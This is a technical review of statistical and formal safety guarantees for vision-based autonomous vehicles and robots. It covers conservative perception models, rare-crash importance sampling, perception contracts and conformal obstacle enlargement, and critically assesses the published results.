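The printed theorem omits the outer probability, but that probability follows from how $\alpha_{MC}$ is divided among the bins. According to the abstract of the conference version, *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), the model is conservative with a "user-specified probability".

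The theorem has two explicit assumptions. The motion model must include every state that the real car could reach, and $\delta_s$ must be at least as large as the true variation within each bin:

$$\delta_s \ge \max_{x \in s} P_x(\text{detect}) - \min_{x \in s} P_x(\text{detect})$$

The fitted curve only estimates this variation. Cleaveland and colleagues report that the second assumption largely held in their tests, and they leave a theoretical treatment of it to future work. The binomial intervals also require that the frames be independent and come from the same conditions in which the system will be used. In the model, each detection is an independent random draw whose probability depends only on the car's state.

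Moderate uncertainty about single frames can become great uncertainty about collisions. For example, a simpler car might need only one detection in three frames to stop safely. If the detection probability in each frame is between 0.87 and 0.93, the probability of a collision is between $0.07^3$ and $0.13^3$, or about 0.0003 and 0.0022. The upper limit is more than six times the lower one, and with ten frames it would be almost 500 times the lower one.

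The motion model widens the range further. Even a version with a single detection rate per bin produced a range, because the model did not fix which bin the car would enter next. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) says that such open choices are necessary for a provably conservative analysis, but are also largely why model checking is hard to scale.

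### Two tests in simulation

In the test with the artificial detector, the car started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The calculated range contained the observed share of safe stops for every bin width. Without the extension by $\delta_s$, it did so only for very narrow bins. Taking the intervals directly from the fitted curve worked almost perfectly, but only because the artificial detector followed exactly that type of curve.

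The second test used YOLO11 and images from the driving simulator CARLA. The intervals taken directly from the curve did not contain the true detection probabilities as often as they should have. The team collected 181,000 frames from 500 runs at 6 metres per second to estimate the probabilities for its own method. It then ran 500 braking trials from 20 metres per second, and 330 (66%) ended in a crash, which gives a 95% interval for the crash rate of about 62% to 70%. The paper plots the calculated limits but does not list their values.

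The 181,000 frames come to about 362 per run, so many of them are nearly identical. With 50 equally filled bins, for example, each bin would have 3,620 frames from at most 500 runs. If the network detects the obstacle either in all of a run's frames in a bin or in none of them, the correct interval is about 2.7 times as wide as one that treats the frames as independent.

### Estimating crashes that are too rare to simulate

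A crash rate of 66% is easy to check by simulation, but a car fit for the road would crash so rarely that 500 trials would almost certainly show no crashes. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) proposed a way to estimate the probability of such rare failures in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling of Perception Error Models*.

They replaced the camera network with a *perception error model*, a small network that takes a description of the scene and returns the probability that the real detector would find the obstacle, so the simulator doesn't need realistic images. They trained this model on an older YOLO detector's results for 37,498 obstacles in KITTI. Its inputs were 14 numbers describing properties such as the obstacle's type, position, rotation and how much of it was hidden.

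In the simulated scenario, a car follows another at 70 km/h, starting 15 metres behind it, and the front car stops abruptly. The following car makes an emergency stop if it detects an obstacle within 10 metres. Coming closer than 2 metres counts as a crash. None of the 10,000 ordinary simulations produced a crash.

*Importance sampling* makes crashes common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Suppose a detector misses 1% of frames, independently, and a crash requires ten misses in a row. The true probability is $10^{-20}$. If the simulator forces misses in 90% of frames instead, about 35% of runs crash. Each crash then gets a weight of $(0.01/0.9)^{10}$, or about $2.9 \times 10^{-20}$, and the average over all runs is $10^{-20}$ again. In general, with detection outcomes $a_t$ in states $s_t$, the estimate from $N$ runs is

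$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{crashes}} \ \prod_t \frac{p(a_t \mid s_t)}{q(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $p$ comes from the error model and $q$ is the probability used in the simulation.

Choosing $q$ is the difficult part. Innes and Ramamoorthy adjusted it over ten rounds of 100 simulations, each time learning from the runs that came closest to a crash. The final $q$ left the detector almost unchanged at harmless distances and forced misses where they would prevent timely braking. Of the last 100 simulations, 52 ended in a crash, and the corrected estimate was $5.0 \times 10^{-15}$, with a standard error of $3.8 \times 10^{-15}$.

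A cruder version that detected the obstacle with 50% probability at every distance crashed even more often, in 77 of 100 runs. But those crashes were extremely unlikely, so the estimate was only $2.6 \times 10^{-48}$, some 33 orders of magnitude below the adaptive one. Its standard error was less than a fifth of the estimate, so the discrepancy could not be detected from the standard error alone. The adaptive method may also have missed a more likely kind of crash without this showing in its standard error. Its estimate could not be checked against a true value, because ordinary simulation would take far too long.

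The estimate also depends on the error model being *well calibrated*, meaning that, for example, the real detector finds 99% of the obstacles to which the model assigns a 99% probability of detection. The model's average prediction error (cross-entropy) was 0.226, against 0.260 for always guessing the average detection rate, so the 14 numbers explain only a small part of why the detector misses an obstacle. The model omits ghosts, and the 14 numbers leave out weather, time of day and reflections from the road. Innes and Ramamoorthy consider it "likely untrue" that the available labels are sufficient.

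Even good calibration would not justify $5 \times 10^{-15}$, because the method multiplies probabilities across frames. If one car in 20,000 is a kind the detector never recognises, the true crash probability is at least $5 \times 10^{-5}$, ten billion times the estimate. An error model could be perfectly calibrated for single images and still not show this. The 37,498 obstacles would be too few to rule out such cars at that frequency even if the detector had found every one. The sampling method is useful for finding dangerous sequences of misses, but its result is a property of the error model and should not go into a safety bound as a measured rate.

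### Testing the old intervals in a new environment

Detection rates also change when a car moves to a new environment. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, by Jordan Peper, Yan Miao, Sayan Mitra and Ivan Ruchkin, addresses this by first building and verifying an interval model, then using new images to test whether the model's intervals still hold.

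Write $M_E$ for the real system in the original environment $E$, $M_{E'}$ for the system in the new one, and $\mathcal{M}_E$ for the set of systems that the interval model allows. Peper and colleagues define three properties:

- The model is *statistically sound* if $P_{\text{data}}(M_E \in \mathcal{M}_E) \ge 1 - \alpha$.
- It is *probabilistically safe* if even the worst system in $\mathcal{M}_E$ completes a run safely with probability at least $1 - \beta$.
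- It is *statistically valid* in the new environment if $P(M_{E'} \in \mathcal{M}_E \mid \text{new data}) \ge 1 - \gamma$.

Soundness and safety give a guarantee for the original environment. For the new one, the confidence $1-\gamma$ replaces $1-\alpha$:

$$P\big[\,P(\text{safe run in } E') \ge 1 - \beta\,\big] \ge 1 - \gamma$$

Only the outer probability changes. If the new data contradict the old intervals, the confidence falls towards zero and the guarantee lapses. The method does not calculate how safe the system is in the new environment, which would require a new model.

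To find $1-\gamma$ for a bin, Peper and colleagues start from a uniform prior over all possible error rates, update it with the new images and calculate how much of the resulting distribution lies within the old intervals. In the braking example, the old interval for the detection probability is 0.87 to 0.93. If the detector finds the obstacle in 90 of 100 new frames, the confidence that the interval still holds is about 0.68. If it finds the obstacle in only 70 of 100, the confidence is practically zero. With 900 of 1,000, the confidence exceeds 0.99, so a middling confidence may mean only that there are too few images.

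Peper and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial task in which an agent moves to a waypoint whose position it can only estimate. In four environments with unchanged noise, every run succeeded and the confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments with a strong added bias, the confidence was zero. The method separated the two groups perfectly, but counting successful runs would have done the same, because the success rate in the biased environments was at most 50.5%. They excluded smaller shifts, for which a validation method would be most useful, because they could not clearly label those shifts as inside or outside the model.

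### The mountain car

The vision test used the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. A network estimates the car's position from a noisy image, while the controller receives the exact speed. Peper and colleagues divided position and speed into 1,008 bins and collected 100 images in each. They calculated the probability that the car reaches the top within 200 steps. For the two starting states they report, that probability was at least 0.9991.

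This result provides little information about the network. Both starting states are on the final slope, with the car already moving towards the top at or near its maximum speed. Under the benchmark's standard equations of motion, the car reaches the top from either state within four steps even if it applies its engine in the wrong direction every time, so it would succeed without any vision.

For validation, the team recorded 50 more episodes with the same level of image noise as before. The experiment therefore shows how confidence varies with interval width in an unchanged environment, but not whether the method detects a real change in the images. A smaller $\alpha$ gives wider intervals, which are more likely to contain the new error rates but give a weaker safety guarantee.

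The method needs a lot of data. The original model used 100,800 images, all from states the simulator could set up on command. Fifty episodes of at most 200 steps provide no more than 10,000 new images, or about ten per bin if spread evenly. Splitting each bin by five levels of light would require five times as many images for the same precision. Peper and colleagues call the bin-by-bin comparison sample-inefficient and suggest modelling the errors as a continuous function of the state instead.

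Even these numbers are too low for a guarantee that covers the whole system. The procedure divides $\alpha$ among the possible estimates within a bin but not among the bins, so the 95% confidence applies to each bin separately. Dividing $\alpha$ among all 1,008 bins as well, as in the braking study, would require about 2.6 times as many images for intervals of the same width.

Validation has a similar problem that is harder to fix. The reported confidence is the median over the bins that have new data, so it may be much lower in half of them. Peper and colleagues state their theorem for the minimum, which is more cautious, but they chose to report the median because bins with few images make the minimum very low. Even the minimum does not give the probability that all the bins are valid together, which the theorem requires. If 20 bins each have a confidence of 0.78 and their error rates are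 independent, the chance that all 20 are valid is $0.78^{20}$, less than 1%.

### Conditions that no bin represents

Suppose a team has no frames from between 40 and 45 metres. The braking method's limits on the collision probability remain valid, because an exact binomial interval without data runs from 0 to 1, but they may become too wide to be useful. In the mountain-car method, the validation step skips bins without new images, so the gap does not lower the reported median.

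Neither method has a bin for fog. The braking model sorts frames by the car's distance and speed, so at 20 metres and a given speed, it assigns a foggy frame the same detection interval as a clear one. If the original data contain no fog, the calculation doesn't reveal that omission. Validation can reveal it if the new images include enough fog to change a bin's average, but not if the team collected those images in clear weather too.

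A little fog in the data may not be enough either. Take the simple car that has three frames in which to detect an obstacle, and suppose that its detector succeeds in 90% of clear frames and 20% of foggy ones. If 1% of approaches are foggy, the average detection probability is 0.893, comfortably within the interval from 0.87 to 0.93. A large validation set would confirm that interval with high confidence, and the calculated collision probability would be at most 0.0022. The true figure is

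$$0.99 \times 0.1^3 + 0.01 \times 0.8^3 \approx 0.0061$$

This is nearly three times the supposed upper limit. In fog alone, the car hits the obstacle in 51% of approaches. The per-frame average is correct, but fog lasts for the whole approach. Separate bins for fog would remove this error, just as separate tables for bright and dark images did on the taxiway.

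## Lane keeping proved safe for a simplified model of the camera

The braking and taxiing models assign a probability to every perception error. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois instead sets a bound on the vision system's error and proves that the vehicle stays safe as long as every error is within that bound. The group then measures how often a real network stays within it. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with an imprecise speedometer. If the speedometer is never off by more than 5 mph, a driver who keeps the needle 5 mph below the speed limit will never speed.

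The group now calls such a limit a *perception contract*, which lists the readings that the vision system may produce for each true state of the vehicle. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes two conditions that a contract has to meet. *Correctness* means that the vehicle stays safe whichever allowed readings occur, and *conformance* means that the real vision system produces only allowed readings.

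Hsieh, Li and colleagues applied an early version of the method to two simulated vehicles in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022). One was a small electric car that follows a lane, and the other was a farm robot that drives between rows of crops.

### Working backwards from the steering

The car drives at 2.8 metres per second in a lane four metres wide. A neural network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in each camera image, and further software turns them into two readings: the distance $d$ from the lane centre and the angle $\psi$ between the car and the lane. Ten times a second, the controller sets the steering angle to

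$$\delta = \psi + \arctan\!\left(\frac{0.45\,d}{2.8}\right)$$

up to a maximum of 35 degrees either way.

The car leaves its lane if it strays more than two metres from the centre. The proof uses a stricter condition, that the tracking error $\sqrt{d^2 + \psi^2}$ must never increase from one step to the next, where $d$ is the car's distance from the centre in metres and $\psi$ is its angle to the lane's direction in radians. A car that starts within 1.2 metres of the centre and 15 degrees of the lane's direction has a tracking error of at most 1.23, so under this condition it stays within two metres of the centre.

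Hsieh and colleagues replace the camera, the network and the software behind it with a set of possible readings for each true position and heading. They divide positions and headings into a grid and build the sets for each cell in two steps:

1. Linear regression on simulated images finds the centre of the readings for each true state. This captures any systematic bias, such as placing the car ten centimetres too far left.
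2. An optimisation program finds the reading closest to that centre that would make the controller increase the tracking error from some state in the cell. The allowed readings form a circle that stops just short of it.

With $z^*$ for the true values of distance and angle, the allowed readings $z$ in cell $i$ are those with

$$\lVert z - (A_i z^* + b_i) \rVert \le r_i$$

where the regression supplies $A_i$ and $b_i$, and the optimisation supplies the radius $r_i$. The radius therefore depends on how much error the controller can tolerate around that centre, not on how widely the network's readings scatter.

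For example, suppose a car is one metre left of the centre and points straight along the lane, and the network has no bias. Any steering to the right reduces the tracking error. If the angle reading is correct, the distance reading can place the car almost a metre too close to the centre without harm. If the distance reading is correct, the angle can be off by about nine degrees. But the nearest harmful reading in any direction limits the circle's radius to about 0.16, which allows a distance error of only 16 centimetres. The model therefore excludes many harmless readings.

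The simplified camera model allows only readings that do not increase the tracking error. Hsieh and colleagues also confirmed this with CBMC, a program that checks C code, after combining the model with code for the controller and the car's motion. The proof does not assume that readings are independent, so it still holds if a lasting shadow shifts every reading by the same tolerable amount.

The result applies to the real vision system only if the simplified model allows every reading that system produces. According to Hsieh and colleagues, establishing a formal relationship between the real and simplified perception "remains well beyond available verification techniques". This is partly because the networks are so large. In addition, as on the taxiway, nobody can specify which images belong to a given position, so a verification tool has nothing to check the network against.

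The real system violates the condition. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) call the same two vehicles with their current networks "evidently not safe". When the car is at the edge of the road and faces outwards, the network often fails and the controller steers the car off the road.

### Precision in each part of the lane

Hsieh and colleagues define *precision* as the share of test images in a cell for which the real vision system gives an allowed reading. The remaining share acts as a residual term for perception errors that the proof does not cover. If $\hat p$ is the measured precision in $N$ independent images, the true precision is at least

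$$\hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with confidence $1 - \delta$ (here $\delta$ is a probability, not the steering angle). With 300 images per cell and 90% confidence, the margin is 0.062. That applies to one cell at a time. For 90% confidence in all 160 cells of the finest grid at once, it would have to be about 0.11.

The 2022 paper presents precision as heat maps, which show how it varies with the conditions:

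| Condition | Precision |
|---|---|
| Finest grid, 160 cells | Above 90% in several cells |
| Coarser grids, 40 or 80 cells | Generally lower |
| Two-lane roads only, instead of two, four and six lanes | Higher in the same cells |
| Car near the lane centre and well aligned | Close to zero |
| Car far from the centre and facing outwards | Low |

The values near zero at the lane centre do not indicate danger. A centred car has no tracking error, so almost any inaccuracy increases the error and violates the condition. When Hsieh and colleagues required only that the error stay below 1.27, the low values at the centre disappeared, but those for a car facing outwards near the edge remained. The farm robot showed a similar pattern, with a different network and images from five fields of corn and tobacco at various stages of growth.

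Astorga and colleagues later retested the 2022 method on the car and published figures. They looked at cells in which every training image had led to a safe step. Precision averaged 96.4% across these cells, but it was only 71.4% in the worst one. (They count readings that the model correctly classifies as safe or unsafe, which should be nearly the same thing in cells where almost all readings are safe.)

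Their own contracts replace the circles with decision trees, which can describe more complex shapes. A learning program builds a tree that includes all the safe training readings. A solver then searches for a reading that the tree allows but that would break the safety condition, and the program revises the tree until the solver finds none. These contracts averaged 99.9%, with 99.0% in the worst cell for the simpler of two versions, so much of the shortfall in the 2022 figures came from the circles rather than the network.

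### What a precision of 95% gives

Suppose that precision is 95% in every cell. The proof requires an allowed reading at every step, and this car takes 100 steps in ten seconds. Adding up the failure rates gives

$$P(\text{at least one reading not allowed}) \le 100 \times 0.05 = 5$$

This limit is useless after 20 steps, or two seconds of driving, because by then it has reached 1, and no probability can exceed 1. The true probability depends on how failures cluster, as it did with the missed frames of a stopped car. The chance of 100 allowed readings in a row is about 0.6% if failures are independent, but 95% if they all occur in the same 5% of drives.

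None of these numbers measures the probability of leaving the lane, because a reading outside the circle may be harmless, and even a harmful one moves the car sideways by at most about 20 centimetres before the next image. To calculate the probability of harm from precision, a team would need to know how likely failures are to follow one another and how often a run of them takes the car out of its lane.

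It would also need rates for the situations the car actually meets. Hsieh and colleagues sampled positions and simulated environments uniformly, but a real car spends most of its time near the lane centre. They therefore warn against interpreting precision as a probability of system-level safety.

The sum would be useful if precision were much higher. If the chance of a disallowed reading were at most one in 10,000 at each step, the limit over 100 steps would be 1%. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent images per cell with no failures, by the $3/n$ rule. The formula that Hsieh and colleagues use would require 150 million, because its margin does not shrink when failures are rare.

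### Which errors matter

The best argument for the method is that it identifies the property of perception on which safety depends. A contract shows whether an error of 30 centimetres is dangerous at each position and heading, given the controller, which a benchmark score for lane detection does not. As Luca Carlone of MIT told Quanta Magazine, "You don't need perfect perception." The heat maps also show engineers which images the network should handle better first, namely those taken near the edge of the lane with the camera facing outwards.

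A contract can also expose an error before it causes harm. In an example from Astorga and colleagues, a car in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road is heading towards the middle lane. The network detects only two lanes and places the car in the left one, so the controller keeps the heading instead of steering right. At low speed, the car still meets the safety condition, so an ordinary safety monitor would raise no alarm. But the reading violates the contract, which covers a range of speeds, because the same mistake would be dangerous at a higher speed.

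### Narrowing the operating domain

In the 2022 study, the controller determined the size of the circles, and the images showed how often the readings fell inside them. In the group's later work on landing aircraft, the images instead determine how large the set of allowed readings must be. If the aircraft cannot tolerate errors that large, an algorithm removes the most difficult conditions from the operating domain.

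Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, tested this on a simulated aircraft that approaches a runway from 2.3 kilometres away. A network finds key points on the runway, from which further software calculates the aircraft's position and orientation. The environment varies in two respects, the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. The algorithm repeats three steps:

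1. It fits a set of readings for each state that contains a chosen share of the sampled readings.
2. It calculates everywhere the aircraft could go if any reading in these sets could occur, and checks whether all of it lies within the permitted approach corridor.
3. If not, it removes light conditions that cause large errors, splits the range of starting positions and begins again.

The target was at least 90% conformance. After 12 rounds, the algorithm found a domain with 92.4% conformance in about 40,000 samples. It removed much of the range with very dim or very bright light, as well as a region of nearly normal brightness where glare from the sun hid the runway's key points. It kept some fairly dim conditions because the sun made up for the lack of ambient light.

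All 30 simulated landings inside the domain were safe, while eight of the ten outside it left the corridor. Thirty successes rule out only a failure rate above about 10%. In those 30 landings, 98.6% of roughly 30,000 readings were allowed, which leaves about 14 disallowed readings per landing. The condition of the proof therefore failed repeatedly, even though the landings were safe. For a second set of starting positions, the algorithm returned a combination of positions and light for which all 30 simulated landings failed.

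The team also tested a racing drone with a much less reliable vision system and lowered the target to 70%. Conformance was 72.4%, so the sum of the failure rates exceeds 1 after four steps. Even so, all 20 simulated flights inside the resulting domain were safe, and 19 of 20 outside it were unsafe.

In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) set a stricter goal for the landing aircraft. Its deviation from the planned path, measured by a Lyapunov function, must keep decreasing until the aircraft is within 3.6 metres of it. A program called CROWN checks whether this holds for every allowed reading. If it doesn't, the algorithm shrinks the domain as before.

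The 2025 study used the same simulated light conditions and added Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with varying brightness and artificial snow. The algorithm found a domain for both data sets. If all readings are allowed, the theorem guarantees that the aircraft will approach the planned path and stay near it, but the sampling procedure is again meant to ensure this for only a chosen share of readings.

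That share is also an average over the whole domain. If all the disallowed readings in the 2023 study came from a tenth of the domain, conformance there would be 24%. The procedure uses the same samples to fit the sets and to estimate conformance, although the formula for the margin assumes sets chosen in advance. With tens of thousands of samples the effect is probably small, and a separate calibration set would remove it.

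A domain defined by brightness and sun angle does not account for a dirty lens, and the aircraft would need to detect in flight when it had left the domain. Mitra and colleagues also warn that simulated conditions may not match those in actual use. The landing results come from simulators and altered satellite imagery, whereas a later study of a lunar robot planner measured the planner's sensing assumption on hardware.

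### Correcting readings while driving

A car on the road cannot check whether its perception meets the contract, because that requires knowing the true state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) therefore presents a system that inverts the contract by estimating, for each reading, which true states could have produced it. The system then picks the riskiest of these states and gives the controller the reading that perfect perception would produce there. If the car ahead appears to be 20 metres away but could be only 14, the controller acts as if it were 14.

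A second network estimates the state from the reading. Its weights are random variables, so repeated runs on the same reading give different possible states. Miao and colleagues trained and validated it on 5,000 pairs of readings and true states from three hours of simulated driving. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) describes a related network that outputs an ellipsoid of possible values. Its training penalises large ellipsoids, because an ellipsoid that covered every value would never be wrong but would be useless to the controller.

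Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays safe if two conditions hold. The set of possible states must always include the true one, and any action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The second condition is plausible for braking, because braking hard enough to be safe with a 14-metre gap is also safe with a 20-metre gap. It is harder to meet for steering, because if the car could be near either edge of the lane, the correction for one edge is wrong for the other.

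They tested the method in a driving simulator on a car that keeps its lane and follows another vehicle. Three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car completed all of them safely. With the real networks it completed only the nine in clear weather and failed in all 45 with rain or fog. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, or 73%, and the car took on average only 2.8% longer than with perfect perception. (The result is older than its 2026 publication date suggests: Miao, in *Safe Autonomy*, a master's thesis from 2024, already reported the 73%.)

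In separate test data, the set of possible states included the true state 91.2% of the time. Over 12 steps, the 8.8% failure rate adds up to more than 1, so the theorem again gives no useful probability for a whole drive. Miao and colleagues attribute all 12 remaining failures to moments when the set did not include the true state.

The results also depended on the steering controller. The correction made all 15 bad-weather scenarios safe with one controller, 12 with another and six with the third, although the vision networks and the correction were the same. Some controllers may have steered the car into states where the estimates were worse, or may have been less tolerant of wrong estimates. The 73% applies to these particular combinations of perception and steering, and a new controller would need its own test.

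## A walking robot that enlarges the obstacles it sees

For the lane-keeping car, adding up the failure rates of single images gave a limit that was useless after two seconds. Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Perceive With Confidence*, avoid this sum by making a whole room the unit of the guarantee. They take a pretrained vision model, enlarge every obstacle it reports, and let a four-legged robot walk only where no enlarged obstacle stands. A calibration set of rooms determines the size of the enlargement. In a new room, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, the enlarged obstacles cover all the real ones in view, from every position the robot might take. (The conference version, *Perceive With Confidence* (2024), covers only vision models that output boxes.)

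### One score per room

The vision model is 3DETR, a network that turns the output of a depth camera into boxes around objects. Seen from above, each box is a rectangle, and enlarging it by $q$ metres moves all four sides outwards by $q$.

In each calibration room, Mei and colleagues know where the obstacles really are. They run the network on the view from every position $s$ in a fixed set $S$ and find the smallest enlargement that works for all of them:

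$$U_i = \min\{\,q : \text{boxes enlarged by } q \text{ cover all obstacles in view from } s, \text{ for every } s \in S\,\}$$

A room's score is therefore the enlargement needed from the worst viewing position. If 0.1 metres is enough from most positions but 0.7 metres is needed from one corner, the score is 0.7. Obstacles hidden behind others do not count towards the score, because the planner stays out of any space the robot has not yet seen. The usual conformal rule then gives one enlargement, $\hat q$, from the sorted scores, and the robot applies it to every box.

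Unlike the conformal shield on the taxiway, this method stays valid when the planner changes which positions the robot visits, because the score already covers every position in the set. The guarantee also still holds when errors last for a whole run, because it requires the rooms to be independent but not the images. If the network cannot recognise a certain chair from anywhere, the room counts as one bad room, however many images show the chair.

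The robot also relies on the worst case when it combines images. Its first map contains very large obstacles. With each new image, it keeps as occupied only the area that every image so far has marked as occupied, so the obstacles shrink quickly. This would be reckless with an ordinary detector, since one bad view could erase a real chair from the map for the rest of the run. But in at least $1-\epsilon$ of rooms, no view leaves an obstacle uncovered, so the combined map doesn't either. A planner that never leaves the free space then gives

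$$P(\text{collision}) \le P(\text{some view leaves an obstacle uncovered}) \le \epsilon$$

In the general form of a decomposed bound, $\epsilon$ limits the whole term for perception errors. The other terms are zero under the assumptions that the obstacles stand still, the robot knows its own position, and the planner works. The perception term still has a small gap because $S$ must be a finite sample of the positions in a room, and a walking robot also takes images between those positions.

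### A new room and an unlucky calibration set

The guarantee uses $\epsilon$ for the new room and $\delta$ for the calibration set. A team collects its calibration rooms once and uses the resulting enlargement in every later room. If those calibration rooms happened to be easy, the enlargement will be too small from then on. The plain conformal guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Mei and colleagues use a stricter version, in which, with probability $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration rooms, the chance of an uncovered obstacle in a new room is at most $\epsilon$. They set $\epsilon = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.01$.

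If the enlargement is the $k$-th smallest of $N$ scores, the share of new rooms for which it suffices depends on the calibration set and follows a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $N+1-k$. With 400 calibration rooms, the plain rule takes the 341st score, and there is a nearly 50% chance that this enlargement suffices for less than 85% of new rooms. Reducing that chance to 1% requires the 357th score.

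Small values of $\epsilon$ require many rooms. Even the largest score is enough only if $(1-\epsilon)^N \le \delta$, which for $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$ means about 4,600 rooms. The chosen value of 0.15 is much looser and allows an uncovered obstacle in about one room in seven. That fraction is measured over rooms, not walks, so a robot that works in the same home every day may meet the same uncovered obstacle repeatedly if its home has one.

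### Simulated chairs and real ones

The simulated rooms measured eight by eight metres and contained one to five chairs modelled on real furniture. The 400 calibration rooms gave an enlargement of 0.75 metres on each side, so a chair 0.6 metres wide became an obstacle 2.1 metres wide. In Mei and colleagues' tests, the robot never hit a chair and reached its goal in 90% of rooms. In 7% of rooms it marked part of a chair as free space, which they call a misdetection. They generally tested in 100 new rooms. With that many, the 95% upper confidence limit is about 13% for the misdetection rate, just within the permitted 15%, and 3% for the collision rate.

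For comparison, a conformal method that averages the error over positions, instead of taking the worst, enlarged the boxes by only 0.05 metres. With the original planner settings, it led to misdetections in 54% of rooms and collisions in 14%. When the planner gave ten times more weight to the remaining distance to the goal, misdetections rose to 64%, though collisions fell to 2%. With the method that uses the worst error, the same change raised misdetections from 0% to 2%. In another comparison, the robot enlarged each box more when the network's confidence was lower. It reached 97% of its goals, but with misdetections in 67% of rooms and collisions in 3%.

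A physical Unitree Go1 robot walked through 30 arrangements of four to eight chairs, enlarging the obstacles it saw by 0.73 metres, a value taken from simulation. It collided in three trials, while the averaging method collided in half. This result is compatible with the 15% bound on the collision rate, but the upper confidence limit is 24%, so the trials alone don't establish the bound.

Perception may not have caused all three collisions. The averaging method had a misdetection in every trial, and Mei and colleagues report a 93.3% reduction, which leaves misdetections in two of the 30 trials. At least one collision therefore seems to have happened even though the map covered every chair. If so, its cause falls under the terms that the proof assumes to be zero.

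Strictly speaking, the guarantee did not apply to these trials, because the calibration rooms were simulated and had fewer chairs. Mei and colleagues chose a depth camera to limit the difference between simulation and reality.

Mei and colleagues then raised the robot's average speed from 0.4 to 1.5 metres per second and tested it in 15 more rooms. It hit a chair in three of them (20%) and reached the goal in eight. The averaging method hit a chair in ten and reached the goal in five. The 20% is above $\epsilon$, but if the true rate were exactly 15%, three or more collisions in 15 trials would occur about 40% of the time. They kept the old enlargement because only the speeds had changed, not the sampled positions. This assumes that the images and the robot's estimate of its own position are as good at 1.5 metres per second as at 0.4. They could not check for misdetections in the fast runs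 because recording the true positions of the chairs slowed the system too much.

### From boxes to full 3D shapes

A box fits a chair poorly, particularly when the chair is at an angle. When Mei and colleagues rotated the simulated chairs at random, the necessary enlargement rose to 1.10 metres and the robot often got stuck.

The second vision model, NU-MCC, reconstructs the scene in three dimensions, including surfaces that the camera cannot see. For each point in space, it predicts the distance to the nearest surface. The robot treats a point as occupied if this distance is below a threshold and projects the occupied points onto a floor plan. Raising the threshold enlarges every obstacle, so the calibration can set the threshold instead of a separate enlargement. A room's score is the lowest threshold at which the floor plan covers all visible obstacles from every position.

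With 300 calibration rooms, 812 positions and the same $\epsilon$ of 0.15, the robot again had no collisions in 100 new rooms, and misdetections stayed below the limit. It reached more goals than with boxes, an improvement of 46% according to the paper's abstract and 40% according to its results section. The guarantee is identical, so the gain comes from a better description of the obstacles.

### Why any vision model can have this guarantee

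The derivation does not require the vision model to be good. Suppose a network ignores the camera and always outputs one small box in the middle of the room. Since the room is eight metres wide, enlarging the box by four metres on each side covers the whole room. Calibration would give an enlargement close to that, and the guarantee would hold for any $\epsilon$ that the number of rooms permits. The robot would be safe because the enlarged box would leave it no space to move. If a network output no boxes, there would be nothing to enlarge, the score would be infinite, and the robot would have to treat the whole room as occupied.

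The user chooses $\epsilon$, so it contains no information about the network. The enlargement is what the calibration measures. These are the simulation results for the same $\epsilon$ of 0.15, with and without further training (fine-tuning) of the network on similar rooms:

| Rooms for fine-tuning | Rooms for calibration | Enlargement | Misdetections | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0.75 m | 7% | 90% |
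| 100 | 300 | 0.68 m | 1% | 89% |
| 200 | 200 | 0.64 m | 1% | 94% |
| 300 | 100 | 0.93 m | 2% | 76% |

The robot had no collisions in any row. Fine-tuning on 200 rooms reduces the enlargement by 11 centimetres, which reflects better perception. The network in the last row had the most training but needs the largest enlargement, because with only 100 calibration rooms, $\delta$ raises the chosen score to the 94th of 100, far into the tail. The enlargement therefore depends on both the quality of the network and the number of calibration rooms, and a fair comparison of two networks must use the same number for both.

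If the original network's 0.75 metres is the 357th smallest of 400 scores, then in 44 calibration rooms its boxes fell short by at least that much from at least one position. The averaging method gives 0.05 metres, so the same network is nearly right from most positions. An average benchmark score would mostly reflect these easy views.

Enlarging each box by 0.73 metres on every side closes any gap between two chairs narrower than about 1.5 metres, even when both boxes are exactly right. The narrow passages in the hardware trials were about 1.8 metres wide, which left the robot about 0.4 metres to walk through.

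### Separate limits for missed failures and false alarms

The guarantee limits uncovered obstacles but not floor wrongly marked as blocked. An earlier method, from *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022), limits both kinds of error. It leaves the robot's perception and steering unchanged and trains a second network to raise an alarm before the robot fails. After an alarm, a drone might hover in place.

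Here too, a whole run in a new environment counts as one trial. A *missed failure* is a run that fails without an earlier alarm, and a *false alarm* is an alarm during a run that would not have failed. In safety-check terms, a missed failure is a false acceptance and a false alarm is a false rejection.

The bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $N$ training environments,

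$$\text{error rate} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{D + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $D$ measures how far training has moved the predictor from a starting point chosen before seeing the data. Even if $D$ is zero, the square root adds 2.2 percentage points for 10,000 environments and $\delta = 0.01$.

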